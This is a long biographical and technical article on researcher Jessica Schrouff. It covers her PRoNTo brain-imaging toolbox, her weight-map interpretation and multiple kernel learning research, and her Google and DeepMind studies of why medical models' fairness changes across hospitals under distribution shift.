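# Jessica Schrouff: from machine learning for brain imaging to fairness research at Google DeepMind and GSK

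## Jessica Schrouff's career and the terms her work uses

Jessica Schrouff is a machine-learning researcher who works on fairness in medical AI. She has left DeepMind and is now Director of Responsible AI at GSK, the British drug company. "Responsible AI" is the usual label for work on making models safe, fair, robust, private and open to inspection. She first became known for PRoNTo, a free software toolbox for applying machine learning to brain scans. Her best-known later work, done at Google and DeepMind, is a 2022 study of why a medical model that is fair in one hospital can be unfair in another, and a 2024 study of when rebalancing a model's training data makes it fairer.

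Schrouff summarizes her career in six lines, without dates, in *Trustworthy AI*, a lecture she gave as a GSK employee. Most of the dates below therefore come from the affiliations on her papers and the records of a European fellowship. An affiliation shows where an author did the work, and it can lag behind a job change by some months.

### Liège, Stanford and University College London

Schrouff trained as an electrical engineer with a focus on neuroscience. She defended her doctoral thesis at the University of Liège, in Belgium, on 22 March 2013. The thesis was about what classifiers can add to the study of brain function. A classifier is a model that assigns each case, such as a scan or a patient record, to one of several categories. Christophe Phillips, a brain-imaging researcher at Liège, supervised the thesis. Janaina Mourão-Miranda, who later supervised Schrouff in London, sat on the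 jury.

A Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for researchers who move between countries, funded most of her postdoctoral years. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists the grant as running from 1 July 2015 to 21 November 2018 in *Decoding memory processing from experimental and spontaneous human brain activity*. According to Schrouff's own report to the funder, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, she spent two years at Stanford University under the neurologist Josef Parvizi and one year in the computer science department of University College London (UCL) under Mourão-Miranda. Stanford, unlike Liège, had epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. As Schrouff explained in CORDIS's *Rare access to patients with intercranial implants gives some insight*, these electrodes track brain activity by the millisecond, while the scans she used in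 her doctorate had a resolution of 6 to 12 seconds.

The exact date of her move to London is unclear. Two years from July 2015 would put it in the summer of 2017, but the year-long reporting period that seems to match her time at UCL began on 1 March 2017. The move falls somewhere in that year. It is also unclear when she first worked with Stanford. The csauthors.net publication list *Jessica Schrouff* includes a 2014 workshop paper on decoding memory from electrode recordings, so the collaboration may well predate the fellowship.

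Schrouff worked with the same few people through these years. In 2016 she published a method for decoding electrode recordings with Mourão-Miranda, Phillips and Parvizi, according to CORDIS's list of papers for the grant. She also contributed to a study by Parvizi's group of how the brain handles arithmetic. In 2018 she and Mourão-Miranda wrote a short paper on whether neuroscientists can draw conclusions from the maps that decoding models produce.

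### A start-up, and a model that reads code

By May 2019 Schrouff had left neuroscience for Prodo Tech, a London start-up that wanted to repair computer programs automatically. As a first step, Schrouff, Wohlfahrt and colleagues built a model that predicts what type of value each element of a JavaScript program holds, such as a number, a piece of text or a function (*Inferring Javascript types using Graph Neural Networks*, 2019). JavaScript does not make programmers declare types, so a mismatch can go unnoticed until the program goes wrong.

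The team collected 10,268 files from GitHub for training and 3,539 for testing, with no project appearing in both sets. They turned each file into a graph. The nodes are the elements of the program's syntax, and the edges link an element to its component parts, to the place that defines it or to its next use. A graph neural network passes information along the edges, so its result for each element depends on that element's neighbours, and then assigns each element to one of eight types. To get the correct answers for training, the team ran the projects' own tests and recorded the types that appeared.

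The better of two versions scored 90.79% on the test files, and the simpler one scored 87.25%. An earlier system had reached 81%, but Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, since that system chose among more types and labelled only function parameters. The scores cover only 226,878 of the 1,043,333 elements in the test files. Most of the others had no known type to check against. The team left out a further 64,631 whose type is obvious from the syntax, because including them would have inflated the score.

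In hindsight, one small experiment looks like her later work. The team replaced the descriptive variable names in a short function, such as "array" and "result", with single letters. The model still got most of the variables right. But it had been rightly unsure about one element that could hold any type, and it now predicted text with some confidence. It had evidently learned something from programmers' naming habits as well as from the structure of the code. This example covers only one function, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

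Neither the paper nor her lecture gives the date she arrived at Prodo, but she stayed only briefly, because she joined Google the same year.

### Google, DeepMind and GSK

The year 2019 comes from the biography in *Challenges for responsible machine learning in healthcare*, an undated seminar notice from King's College London. The biography gives her title as Senior Research Scientist at Google Research, and it omits Prodo, going straight from the fellowship to Google. In her lecture, Schrouff divides her subsequent work into two stages: "DeepMind / Google Health", on AI for healthcare, and then "Google Research / DeepMind", on responsible AI. DeepMind is the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014; Google Health and Google Research were other Google divisions.

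*Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, December 2020) describes a way to explain a model's predictions in terms that doctors use, such as exposure to a drug that harms the kidneys. An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, measurements and treatments. Schrouff was the corresponding author, with a Google Research address, and her co-authors came from all three divisions. So the first stage fits between 2019 and the end of 2020. It is unclear whether DeepMind employed her in that stage or she only worked alongside its health researchers.

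That paper already touches on fairness. An earlier model of the same design had predicted kidney injury less well for women than for men, so the team tested whether a patient's sex influenced the new model, which did not receive sex as an input. That year Schrouff also gave a talk titled *Responsible AI for healthcare at Google*.

Schrouff then moved from Google Research to DeepMind. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists her affiliation as Google Research, with the footnote "Now at DeepMind", so she had changed posts by the time the final version came out. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) lists it as Google DeepMind, the laboratory's name since 2023.

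Alexander D'Amour and Silvia Chiappa co-wrote both fairness papers with Schrouff. D'Amour was at Google Research for the first and Google DeepMind for the second, while Chiappa was at DeepMind for both. Katherine Heller, a co-author in 2022, had come to Google from the statistics faculty at Duke University, where she developed a sepsis detection system that Duke's hospital uses, according to Google Research's *Katherine Heller*.

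Schrouff's start date at GSK is not public. The *Summer School Schedule* of the van der Schaar Lab, a Cambridge research group, lists her as GSK's Director of Responsible AI but gives no year. The earliest dated evidence is in a copy of her Bluesky feed, where on 19 May Schrouff (2025) advertised jobs on GSK's Responsible AI team in London. That puts the move between the 2024 paper and the spring of 2025.

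### Workshops and Women in Machine Learning

While at Google, Schrouff also helped to run a series of workshops on fairness at NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. She organised the first, in 2020, with Awa Dieng, Matt Kusner, Golnoosh Farnadi and Fernando Diaz. Researchers had by then defined several statistical measures of fairness and trained models to meet them. In *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*, Dieng, Schrouff and colleagues considered this work an important first step with evident shortcomings. They proposed complementing it with causality, which starts from a model of what influences what, and interpretability, which starts from the people who have to understand the algorithm. They thought interpretability was sometimes the more practical of the two.

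The second workshop, on 13 December 2021, kept causality and replaced interpretability with robustness, a model's ability to keep working when its data change. Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey and Miriam Rateike joined Schrouff, Dieng and Farnadi as organisers. *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Causality and Robustness*, by Schrouff, Dieng and colleagues, lists "How do fairness guarantees hold under distribution shift?" among the open questions for the day. Schrouff's 2022 paper addresses the same question, and two of her co-authors on it took part in the workshop, Dieng as an organiser and Chiappa as an invited speaker. Schrouff is the first-named editor of the proceedings. A third edition, on causality and privacy, followed in 2022.

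She has also long been committed to Women in Machine Learning (WiML), an organisation that supports women in the field. Her Bluesky profile lists "WiML board/volunteer" but gives no dates for her time on the board. Her 2020 talk on healthcare at the WiML workshop was a sponsor's talk, so she was speaking for Google. According to King's College London, she also founded the Women in Neuroscience Repository. She worked on a survey that several such groups ran in 2023 on how people in AI experience their workplaces, and the paper came out in June 2025.

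### Two measures of fairness, and why they conflict

In her lecture, Schrouff defines unfairness as "Disparities in model output across demographic groups". The characteristic that separates the groups, such as age, sex or ethnicity, is called the sensitive attribute. The definition does not specify which disparities count, and her papers mostly use two measures.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often a model makes a positive prediction. If a model flags 30% of men and 25% of women as ill, the gap is 5 percentage points. Calculating it doesn't require knowing who is actually ill.

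The equalized odds gap measures how much a model's predictions differ between groups among people with the same true outcome. It compares the groups' true positive rates (the share of ill people the model identifies) and their false positive rates (the share of healthy people it wrongly flags as ill). In the lecture, Schrouff adds the two differences together. Taken literally, the formula in the 2022 paper compares ill people in one group with healthy people in the other, which would give a perfect model the largest possible gap. The 2024 paper correctly states the condition that the prediction must not depend on the group once the true outcome is fixed.

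Schrouff uses an example to show that the measures conflict. Suppose 40% of group a and 60% of group b have a condition, and a classifier makes no mistakes. It flags 40% of group a and 60% of group b, so its demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points. It also identifies everyone with the condition and raises no false alarms in either group, so its equalized odds gap is zero.

The classifier could close the first gap by flagging 50 of the 100 people in each group, but this would open the second. It would have to flag 10 of the 60 healthy people in group a and miss 10 of the 60 ill people in group b. The false positive rates would then differ by about 17 points, and so would the true positive rates. Adding the two differences, as Schrouff does, gives an equalized odds gap of about 33 points.

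If a classifier catches a share *t* of the ill and wrongly flags a share *f* of the healthy in both groups, its equalized odds gap is zero. It flags 0.4*t* + 0.6*f* of group a and 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of group b. The difference is 0.2 × (*t* − *f*), which is zero only if *t* equals *f*, meaning that the model flags healthy people as readily as ill ones, as a coin toss would. So no useful classifier can pass both tests when the condition is more common in one group than in the other.

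Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and Schrouff and colleagues decline to recommend one for every case because the choice depends on the context. Equalized odds may suit medicine because it lets a model follow real differences in illness, but its usefulness depends on how accurately the data record who is ill. Schrouff's usual example of this problem is an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's needs. Black patients had poorer access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Measured against cost, such a model could have an equalized odds gap of zero and still pass over sick Black patients.

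### Distribution shift and causal graphs

Both gaps depend on the population as well as the model. If the perfect classifier is moved to a second hospital, where half of each group has the condition, its demographic parity gap falls from 20 points to zero, even though the model is unchanged. Moving it from the second hospital to the first would create a gap where there was none.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Schrouff and colleagues sort shifts by what changes. The groups may change, as when one hospital has older patients. The features, meaning the model's inputs, may change, as when a clinic takes its photographs with a different camera. The labels, meaning the outcomes the model predicts, may change because a disease is more common in the new place or because doctors there diagnose it differently. A compound shift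 directly changes more than one of the three. A new imaging device could cause one by producing different pictures and, if some people can get access to it more easily than others, by also bringing in different patients with different rates of disease.

Causal graphs make the word "directly" precise. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In a graph for skin disease, one arrow runs from the patient's age to the skin condition, because some conditions become more common with age. Others run from age and from the condition to the photograph, because both affect how the skin looks. To represent a shift, the researcher adds a node for the hospital and draws an arrow from it to each variable the hospital directly affects.

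Suppose that a condition is more common at the second hospital than at the first. If the second hospital's patients are older, but patients of any given age are no more likely to have the condition than at the first, there is an arrow from hospital to age and none from hospital to the condition. If 70-year-olds at the second hospital have the condition more often than 70-year-olds at the first, there is an arrow from hospital to the condition as well, and the shift is compound. The overall disease rate is higher in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing patients of the same age.

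The direction of the arrows also matters. In the skin example, the outcome causes the features, because the disease changes how the skin looks in the photograph. When a model uses the text of a product review to predict whether readers will find it helpful, the features cause the outcome. Schrouff and colleagues found that the same correction to the training data can work well when the outcome causes the features and reduce accuracy when the features cause the outcome. Researchers have to draw the graph largely from knowledge of the subject, and it is usually a simplification. Schrouff and colleagues left medical history and symptoms out of their skin-disease graph because only one of the datasets included them.

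## PRoNTo and machine learning for brain imaging

A brain scan divides the brain into as many as 500,000 small cubes, called voxels, and records a value for each. To compare two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at houses, the standard analysis tests each voxel separately for a difference in its values. This works well when a region responds strongly, but it can miss an effect that consists of slight differences at many voxels, none large enough to be detected on its own. A classifier can detect such an effect because it uses all the voxels at once and learns which combination of values best separates the conditions. It can also make predictions about new scans, which might one day help doctors diagnose patients.

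In her 2013 thesis, Schrouff tried classifiers on two difficult problems. Both studies used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The first tested the theory that the brain repeats patterns of activity from learning while a person rests afterwards. Volunteers rested before and after a learning task, and before and after a control task. A classifier detected traces of the learning task in the rest period that followed it, while a search for independent brain networks found nothing to support the theory. In the second study, people with Parkinson's disease and healthy older people imagined walking at three speeds. A classifier told the two groups apart with 86% accuracy, using activity in brain regions that Schrouff had chosen in advance. She concluded that classifiers usefully complement older methods, but that neuroscientists still needed easier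 ways to use them.

### How PRoNTo works

*PRoNTo* (Schrouff, Rosa and colleagues, 2012) dates the Pattern Recognition for Neuroimaging Toolbox, or PRoNTo, to June 2012 and lists nine developers. The toolbox has a graphical interface, whereas most existing tools were small pieces of code or required programming skills, according to *Pattern Recognition for Neuroimaging Toolbox* (Schrouff, Rosa and colleagues). PRoNTo is free, but it runs in MATLAB, which is commercial software.

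In one of the team's examples, a volunteer looked at eight kinds of picture during 12 runs in an fMRI scanner. The task is to work out from a scan whether the volunteer was looking at a face or a house.

The user first loads the scans and enters what the volunteer was seeing during each one. Another program must already have corrected the scans for head movement and fitted them to a standard brain. Each run has about nine scans for each kind of picture, which gives 108 scans for faces and 108 for houses.

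Next, the user chooses which voxels the model may use as features. These can cover the whole brain or a single region. The team got better results from the visual cortex alone than from the whole brain. As a check, they tried a patch of the image outside the brain, and the classifier did no better than chance.

PRoNTo then computes a kernel, a table that records how similar each scan is to every other. In the simplest case, it multiplies the values of two scans voxel by voxel and adds up the results. For 100 scans of 300,000 voxels each, the data contain 30 million values but the kernel has only 10,000. The classifier can work from this much smaller table because its weights are always a combination of the training scans:

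*w* = *α*₁*y*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*y*₂*x*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*y*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* is a scan, *y* is its label (+1 for a face, −1 for a house) and *α* is the influence that training gives that scan. Training therefore finds one number per scan, plus a constant, instead of one per voxel. This saves a lot of computing, but the model can still overfit, because with so many voxels and so few scans, countless sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly, most of them by accident. The algorithm therefore also penalizes large weights.

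The user can train several kinds of model. The most common in Schrouff's work is the support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes while allowing some errors. To measure the model's accuracy fairly, PRoNTo uses cross-validation. It trains the model on 11 runs, tests it on the twelfth, and repeats this until every run has been tested. Keeping whole runs together matters because scans taken seconds apart are very similar.

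A permutation test then checks whether the accuracy could be due to chance. PRoNTo shuffles the labels, retrains the model and records its score, perhaps 100 times. If the models trained on shuffled labels rarely score as well as the original, the scans probably contain information about what the volunteer saw. PRoNTo can also draw a weight map, an image showing how much each voxel contributes to a linear model's prediction. For faces and houses, the largest weights were in visual areas, including the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces.

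In 2013 Schrouff, Rosa and colleagues published a paper, also called *PRoNTo*, with further examples of questions the toolbox could answer. In one, they used a classifier to identify which of three London centres had scanned each of 269 healthy people, based on structural MRI scans, which show anatomy instead of activity. Its average accuracy across the centres was 98.7%, which works out at four mistakes. The team warned that a classifier will use any difference between two groups, so if a study scans its patients in one hospital and its healthy volunteers in another, the model may learn to recognize the hospital. They advised researchers to match the groups for age, gender and scanning centre. Schrouff's later work on medical AI deals with the same problem.

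### Why a weight map is hard to read

Neuroscientists usually want to know where in the brain the information is, as well as whether it exists. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe and colleagues criticised the habit of concluding that the regions with the largest weights on the map carry the signal.

Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and a second records only that noise. The signal is 1 when the person sees a face and 0 when they see a house. On one trial the person sees a face and the noise is 3, so the sensors read 4 and 3. On the next, the person sees a house and the noise is 4, so both sensors read 4. The first sensor gives the same reading on both trials, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives 1 and then 0, which is the signal.

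A linear model that has learned this gives the first sensor a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1. The two look equally important on a weight map, although the second carries no signal. The second sensor helps the model by cancelling the noise, but its weight is not evidence of brain activity related to faces. A standard test of that sensor alone would correctly find no difference between faces and houses.

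Removing the small weights does not help either, because every prediction depends on all the weights together. Without the small ones, it is a new model whose accuracy nobody has measured.

### Ranking regions and building them into the model

Schrouff's first response was to summarize the weight map by region. *Localizing and comparing weight maps generated from linear kernel machine learning models* (Schrouff, Cremers and colleagues, 2013) uses an atlas to divide the brain into named regions, averages the size of the weights in each region, and ranks the regions by that average. This makes a map easier to compare with other studies, but every region still gets some weight, so any cut-off, such as the top ten, is arbitrary. Averaging also can't show whether a region carries signal or helps the model cancel noise.

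Five years later, Schrouff, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Anatomical or Functional Knowledge in Whole-Brain Multiple Kernel Learning Models*, put the regions into the model from the start. Multiple kernel learning builds a separate kernel for each region and combines them:

*K* = *d*₁*K*₁ + *d*₂*K*₂ + … + *d*ₘ*K*ₘ

The shares *d* cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The algorithm learns them together with the voxel weights inside each region, and its penalty pushes many shares to exactly zero. The model uses only the regions with non-zero shares, so listing them requires no cut-off. The team rescaled the kernels beforehand so that large regions would not dominate.

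They compared the method with an ordinary SVM on three tasks, using three atlases. The AAL atlas follows the brain's visible anatomy, the Brodmann atlas is based mainly on cell structure, and the HCP atlas combines several kinds of MRI. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over the two classes, of multiple kernel learning and then of the SVM.

| Task | AAL | Brodmann | HCP |
|---|---|---|---|
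| Faces or houses (one person) | 98.2 / 93.1 | 96.3 / 91.2 | 100.0 / 94.9 |
| Famous or unfamiliar faces (one person) | 73.1 / 65.4 | 75.0 / 67.3 | 67.3 / 67.3 |
| Dementia or healthy (100 people) | 66.0 / 67.0 | 68.0 / 70.0 | 65.0 / 63.0 |

Multiple kernel learning did better on faces and houses, where a few visual regions hold most of the information. It had no clear advantage on dementia, which affects much of the brain. The results for famous faces are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only 52 images and the gap of almost 8 points with the AAL atlas comes from four of them. With the HCP atlas, multiple kernel learning did not beat chance on this task by the team's own test.

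The lists of regions also need careful reading, because a region can be missing from a list and still be informative. With the HCP atlas, the model separated faces from houses perfectly without selecting the fusiform face area. Yet the left and right fusiform regions of the AAL atlas alone gave 99.5% accuracy. In the dementia task, the hippocampus, which is central to memory, ranked first with the HCP atlas but in the lower half with the Brodmann atlas. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that when two regions carry similar information, the penalty may lead the model to keep one and neglect the other.

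They claim only that the method identifies a set of regions sufficient for the prediction. It can't explain why each region helps, so the noise-cancelling problem remains. They recommend separate tests of the regions to find out.

### Recordings from inside the brain

At Stanford, Schrouff applied the same methods to recordings from electrodes that surgeons had placed in epilepsy patients' brains to locate their seizures. In *Decoding memory processing from electro-corticography in human posteromedial cortex* (2014), Schrouff, Foster and colleagues used recordings from eight people to decode memory processing in an area towards the back of the brain's inner surface. They found that machine learning could be more sensitive to certain effects than testing each electrode separately.

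In *Decoding intracranial EEG data with multiple kernel learning method* (2016), Schrouff, Mourão-Miranda and colleagues analysed recordings from three patients who judged whether sums such as "4 + 49 = 53" were correct and whether statements about themselves, such as "I ate pizza this week", were true. They cut the recordings into one-second pieces and trained a model to tell arithmetic from everything else, including rest. They built one kernel for each combination of electrode and frequency band, between 240 and 612 per patient.

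The model was right 89.5% of the time for the first patient, 87.2% for the second and 76.8% for the third. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These figures may be somewhat too high because pieces of the same trial could end up in both the training and the test data, and the team acknowledges that the two were not fully independent.

Combining all the frequencies hardly improved on the best single band, which scored 88.9%, 88.4% and 75.0%, but it let one model search every electrode and frequency at once. In the first patient, the model gave by far the largest share, 17%, to fast activity at an electrode in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the upper part of the brain. Earlier tests of single electrodes had linked that same site to arithmetic. However, the selection changed considerably from one round of cross-validation to the next, so a lower ranking means much less.

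In those recordings, nobody knew for certain which electrodes carried the signal. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience: nonsense?*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added the signal themselves so that they could check a weight map against the truth. They took five minutes of recordings from a Stanford patient at rest, kept 38 good electrodes and divided the time into trials of two imaginary conditions, A and B. They then added an artificial signal to the A trials, varying its strength from 1 to 8 times the background variation and the number of electrodes that received it from 2 to all 38.

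When the signal was strong, the electrodes with the largest weights were those that had received it. False positives, or electrodes that ranked highly without receiving any signal, appeared only when the signal was weak and seldom reached the top ten. Multiple kernel learning produced fewer false positives than the SVM. Standard tests of each electrode were also an imperfect reference because they produced false positives when the signal was strong. For both models, the weights matched the added signal better when the researchers compared whole electrodes instead of individual time points.

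Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concluded that researchers can trust the weights in some cases. But it is hard to know which case applies, because real recordings from eight patients covered the whole range from weak to strong signals. Noise-cancelling depends on how closely the noise at one electrode follows the noise at another. The simulation used noise from one patient's brain and did not vary this relationship, so it can't rule out that weights mislead more often when noise is more strongly shared, as it may be in fMRI data.

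### The toolbox today

Other researchers still use PRoNTo. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis of face and word encoding fMRI* used version 3 to study people with epilepsy, and *Electrophysiological dynamics of antagonistic brain networks reflect attentional fluctuations* applies PRoNTo's multiple kernel learning to electrode recordings. Schrouff's former collaborators continue to develop the software, and a 2026 conference poster, *PRoNTo v3.1* by Mourão-Miranda, Tsirlis and Phillips, presents the latest version. Schrouff is not an author of the poster or of the underlying technical report, *Elastic-Net Multiple Kernel Learning* by Mourão-Miranda, Hussain and colleagues (2025), but the poster cites her 2013 paper.

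The new method, elastic-net multiple kernel learning, addresses the problem of similar regions that Schrouff and colleagues pointed out in 2018. If two regions carry identical information and their weights must add up to 1, the old penalty squares the total and gives 1 however the weight is divided, so the model may well drop one region. The new method adds a second penalty, which squares each weight separately and adds the results. This gives 1 if one region has all the weight but only 0.5 if the two share it equally, so the model tends to keep both. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance between the penalties.

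On faces and houses, the new method and the old one both scored 97.2%, but the new one kept 56 regions instead of 18. It also divided the weight more evenly between the left and right fusiform gyrus, as its designers intended. An ordinary SVM scored 81.0%, down from 93.1% in 2018 with the same volunteer and atlas. Part of the drop may be because the team in 2025 rescaled each region's kernel before adding the kernels together, a step that Schrouff and colleagues had avoided for the SVM because it often lowers accuracy. The new method's lead over the SVM on this task is therefore probably exaggerated.

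The new method also predicted the ages of 102 people between 60 and 90 more accurately, with a typical error of about 5.0 years, against 5.4 for both the older version and a model without multiple kernel learning. On dementia, it scored 71%, above the older version's 66% but below the ordinary SVM's 75%. The poster leaves out the dementia task and concludes that the new method did at least as well as the alternatives on the other two.

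## Google's health research: why a fair medical model can become unfair elsewhere

At Google, Schrouff returned to the problem of finding out what a model relies on, which she knew from brain imaging. She, Mincu and other colleagues studied a neural network that goes through an intensive-care patient's record hour by hour and predicts kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Ranking the network's 70,770 input features one by one, like reading a weight map, gave doctors little useful information; one such ranking put a warming blanket first.

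The team therefore explained predictions using clinical concepts that researchers define by example. To define exposure to a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys, they picked patients who took these drugs and then had a kidney injury, and matched them with patients who had a kidney injury without taking the drugs. They ran both groups' records through the trained network, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the groups using the network's internal activity. If the classifier does better than chance, the network encodes the concept. The classifier also gives the direction in which the activity moves as the concept becomes stronger. The team measured the concept's influence as the change in predicted risk when the activity moves slightly in that direction.

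On artificial data with two concepts and two outcomes, the method correctly linked each outcome to the concept behind it. On real records, antibiotics, which the team used as a sign of infection, influenced the predicted risk, while the painkillers had only a small effect. The team found no sign that the network encoded sex, and the network was about equally accurate for women and men. But they warned that the classifier could have missed it because the chosen patients were too varied, so the network may still use sex. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Mincu and colleagues, 2021) combined concepts with a second technique to explain single predictions as well as a model's general behaviour.

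### Two models whose fairness did not carry over

In the 2022 study, Schrouff and colleagues tested two medical models on new patients, found that the models' fairness changed, and tried to work out why.

The dermatology model uses one to six photographs of a patient's skin and the patient's age and sex to classify the case as one of 26 common conditions or as "other". The team trained it on 12,024 adult cases from a remote diagnosis service with 17 sites in two US states. They tested it on 1,843 remote cases from Colombia and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. A case counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The table gives the percentage of adult cases the model got right, averaged over ten training runs.

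| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |

The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US, 12.86 in Colombia and about 21 in the Australian and New Zealand clinics. The largest gap between groups of skin types was slightly smaller in Colombia (5.5 points) than in the US (6 points), although the US test data had only 53 patients in the group with the darkest skin.

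The intensive-care model uses a patient's first 24 hours of records to predict whether the stay will last more than three days. All the data came from one Boston hospital, and the team treated different types of unit as if they were separate sites. They developed the model with 17,641 patients from general medical, surgical and trauma units and tested it on 10,442 patients from cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes rose from about 1 percentage point to 2.7. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 78.6% to 79.7%, so a hospital that checked only that figure would have missed the wider gap.

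The gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, although accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.2% for patients aged 45 to 64 and barely moved for those over 65. This is a much milder case than the dermatology one. The equalized odds gap did not change significantly for either age or sex.

### How the test works

Schrouff and colleagues draw a causal graph of the task to find out what has changed between sites, then check its variables one at a time. For each variable, they reweight both datasets so that its direct causes have the same distribution at both sites. If the variable's average still differs, the site affects it directly.

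An invented example shows the arithmetic. Older patients make up 20% of site one and 50% of site two. At both sites, 5% of younger patients and 20% of older patients have a disease. The raw disease rates are

- site one: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%
- site two: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

The disease looks more common at site two. The graph has an arrow from age to disease, so the researcher weights each patient by one divided by their age group's share of patients at their site. At site one, a younger patient counts for 1/0.8 = 1.25 and an older one for 1/0.2 = 5. The two age groups then count equally at both sites, and both disease rates become 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%, so only the age mix has shifted between the sites.

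Now suppose that 30% of older patients at site two have the disease. The reweighted rate is still 12.5% at site one, but at site two it is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. Reweighting has removed the effect of age, so the labels must have shifted too, which makes the shift compound.

Real patients do not divide neatly into two age groups, so the team trained a classifier to predict the site from the variable's causes and turned its scores into weights. A patient who is unusual for their site gets a large weight. The team repeated the comparison on 100 random resamples of the data. Photographs have too many pixels to test each one, so the team compared the outputs of a model trained to make diagnoses from the photographs.

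They checked the method on shifts they had created themselves. When they compared the US data with itself, the test raised false alarms 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the expected 5%. When they then removed some of the younger acne patients from one copy of the data, the test correctly found changes in age and acne and none in the photographs.

### What had shifted

In dermatology, the US and Colombian data differed in patients' ages, in how common some conditions were, and in the photographs. The Colombian patients had a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the US, while the balance of the sexes was about the same. After the team reweighted for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories still differed in frequency. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, and actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage, was more common in the Colombian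 data. The photographs differed, including in number, even for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. For older women with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia.

Patients in the cardiac intensive care units were older than those in the general units, and 65% of them were men, against 50%. Patients of the same age and sex also differed between the units in five of 30 types of earlier illness, and similar patients received different treatments. The team found no direct effect on laboratory results and vital signs, or on length of stay. Both negative results are weak because few patients in one kind of unit closely resembled patients in the other. A classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart with 87% accuracy from age, sex, earlier illness and treatment. The team also acknowledged that the test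 for length of stay might have missed a real difference.

Schrouff and colleagues attributed the compound shift in intensive care to the reason for a patient's admission, which determines which unit they enter and affects nearly everything else. The model did not have that information.

### When fairness carries over

Each fairness measure stays the same between sites under a different condition. The demographic parity gap stays the same if each group's inputs have the same distribution at both sites, because the model then flags the same share of each group. The equalized odds gap stays the same if the inputs have the same distribution at both sites among people of the same group with the same true outcome. The error rate for patients with given inputs stays the same if those inputs predict the outcome equally well at both sites. Even then, a group's average accuracy can change if the group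 has a larger share of difficult cases at one site than at the other.

When a skin model uses only photographs, its demographic parity and equalized odds gaps between age groups stay the same at a new site that differs only in having more older patients, because nothing has changed within each age group. If a disease is also more common among older patients there than at the original site, the demographic parity gap can change, but the equalized odds gap does not, provided that the disease looks the same. If the new site uses a different camera, both gaps can change.

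None of these conditions held for the dermatology model. A gap can still stay the same by chance when its condition fails, as the gap between skin types nearly did. The tests therefore show why fairness was not guaranteed to carry over, but not how much of the 12.86-point gap came from the patients' ages, their diseases or the photographs.

### Why compound shifts defeat most remedies

Correcting a model for fairness before it leaves the first site can make it less fair elsewhere. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted a model's predictions in intensive care to equalize odds across age groups. In the general units, the accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it rose from 7 to 11.4, and the equalized odds gap roughly tripled, from 0.05 to 0.16. They had fitted the correction to the general units, and the cardiac units had a different pattern of errors. Such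 a correction is guaranteed to carry over mainly when the sites differ only in their mix of groups.

Adding more varied training data did not help much either. The team trained a dermatology model on the US and Australian data together and tested it in Colombia. Counting only the model's first guess, the age gap was 11.4 points, almost the same as the original model's.

Other methods make assumptions that a compound shift breaks. One corrects for a change in disease rates, but only if each disease looks the same at both sites. Another trains the model not to encode the patient's group or the site, which works when only the images change. In 2021, Harvineet Singh and co-workers proposed keeping only the features that satisfy the conditions for fairness to carry over, but in the intensive-care case no features did. Some methods adapt the model to each new site with a few labelled cases, but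 they offer no guarantees and produce a separate model for every site.

In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) instead calculated an upper bound on the fairness gap that a shift of limited size could produce. A hospital could use this bound to reject a model without knowing what caused the shift. But it would have to know how large the shift might be, and the bounds that Chen and colleagues worked out in detail assume that either features or labels change, not both.

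Schrouff and colleagues concluded that developers should look beyond algorithms for ways to keep a model fair. Developers could choose tasks where an unfair error does less harm, such as outlining a lesion instead of diagnosing it, and collect data early from the places where they expect to use the model. A hospital could run the model silently alongside normal care before letting it affect patients, retrain it on local data if necessary, and keep monitoring its fairness.

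The test itself has important limits:

- It is only as good as the assumed causal graph, and it cannot test anything that a site does not record.
- It requires data from the new site, including diagnoses if the labels are to be tested. A developer cannot run it for a hospital that has yet to collect any.
- It compares only averages. If a blood test has the same average at both sites but varies twice as much at one of them, the test can miss the difference.
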